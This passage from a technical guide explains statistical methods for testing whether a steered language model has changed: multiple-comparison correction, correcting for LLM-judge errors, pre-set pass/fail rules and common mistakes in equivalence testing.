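The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the behaviours it flags. The tester sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with $0.05k/60$. The procedure flags every behaviour up to the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than this threshold:

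| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | Flag |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | Flag |
| 3 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | Flag |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | Don't flag |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0042 | Don't flag |

All later p-values are also above their thresholds. Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would flag only the first behaviour. The more lenient procedure suits a search for side effects, because the tester can recheck a false alarm but may never notice a missed effect. The software library *evalci* (2026) can apply either method to all comparisons, which prevents the user from correcting for only a chosen few.

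The tester then repeats the flagged tests with new prompts. Effects often shrink, because the search picks out those that chance has exaggerated. In Kaplan's preliminary run, for example, harmful training lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points with the original questions and by 12 with new ones.

Behaviours that aren't flagged may still have changed. Ong and colleagues, who used the same correction for their 67 behaviours, could detect only effects larger than 0.10 to 0.12 points on their four-point scale.

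### Errors by the judge

A judge model checks the claims in the reports. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If these rates are the same for both models, the measured difference is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 times the true one. A limit of 1.5 points on the true difference then corresponds to about 1.1 points in the judge's scores, and leaving the limit at 1.5 would make the test too easy to pass.

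Steering may change the style of a model's answers and therefore the judge's error rates. The judge's biases may then not cancel out when it rates the model before and after the change, contrary to what Kaplan argues. For example, if 10% of claims are false in both models' reports, the judge might catch 80% of the false claims in each but wrongly reject 5% of true claims in the base model's reports and 8% in the steered model's terser ones. It would then report 12.5% false claims for the base model and 15.2% for the steered one.

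*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which such differences reversed a result. On biology questions, a Gemma model was 4.8 points more accurate than a Qwen model, but a judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same estimated error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Two unrelated models probably differ more in style than a model and its steered version, but the tester can't assume the problem is absent.

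People should label a sample of claims from each model without knowing which model wrote them. The tester can then estimate the LLM judge's error rates for each model and correct each score with the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that adding test prompts doesn't remove errors caused by the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. Repeating the scoring with a second judge and with reworded instructions gives some idea of how large these errors are.

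For rare failures, a judge's false alarms can make a test impossible to pass. Suppose fewer than 2% of reports may omit a financial warning, and the judge has the error rates above. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that converts such a limit into a threshold for the share of reports the judge flags, then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With 3,000 judged reports and 250 human labels, 50 of them for reports that omit a warning, the threshold is 3.9%. But the judge would flag 5% of reports even if none omitted a warning. The solution here is for people to read every flagged report, and a sample of the rest to estimate how many omissions the judge misses.

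### The decision

The developer applies these rules, which were in the plan before testing began. Each interval is a 90% interval for the change in tool success.

| Result | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −2.3 to +0.3 points | Any change is within the limit | Pass |
| −2.5 to −0.5 points | Success has fallen, but by an acceptable amount | Pass, and report the fall |
| −3.7 to +1.7 points | There may be no change or an unacceptable fall | Too little data |
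| −4.5 to −1.2 points | Success has fallen, perhaps by too much | Too little data to pass |
| −7.4 to −4.0 points | The fall is larger than the limit | Fail |
| No wrong email in 3,000 runs | The rate is below 0.1% | Pass |
| 1 to 6 wrong emails | The rate may be above or below 0.1% | Too little data to pass |
| 7 or more wrong emails | The rate is above 0.1% | Fail |

"Too little data" means the developer doesn't deploy the vector yet. Even one wrong email is a reason to investigate, starting by checking whether the base model makes the same mistake.

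Inconclusive results are common. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. With a limit of 2 points, about 70% of the results for older models and 78% for newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

Someone reviewing another team's test should look for these mistakes:

- The team never stated a limit, or chose it after seeing the results. None of the 16 claims of equivalence that Singh audited gave a limit in advance.
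- The conclusion "no change" relies on a non-significant difference, without an interval.
- The results include only the net change. In Singh's data, 145 comparisons showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of them the models got different questions right.
- The sample size counts repeated answers, claims or turns as if they were independent.
- The team found no harmful cases but didn't test whether its check would catch one.
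- The results list the significant behaviours but not how many the team tested.
- The team kept adding tasks until the result was favourable.
- The steering strength or reasoning setting in the test differs from the one that users will get.
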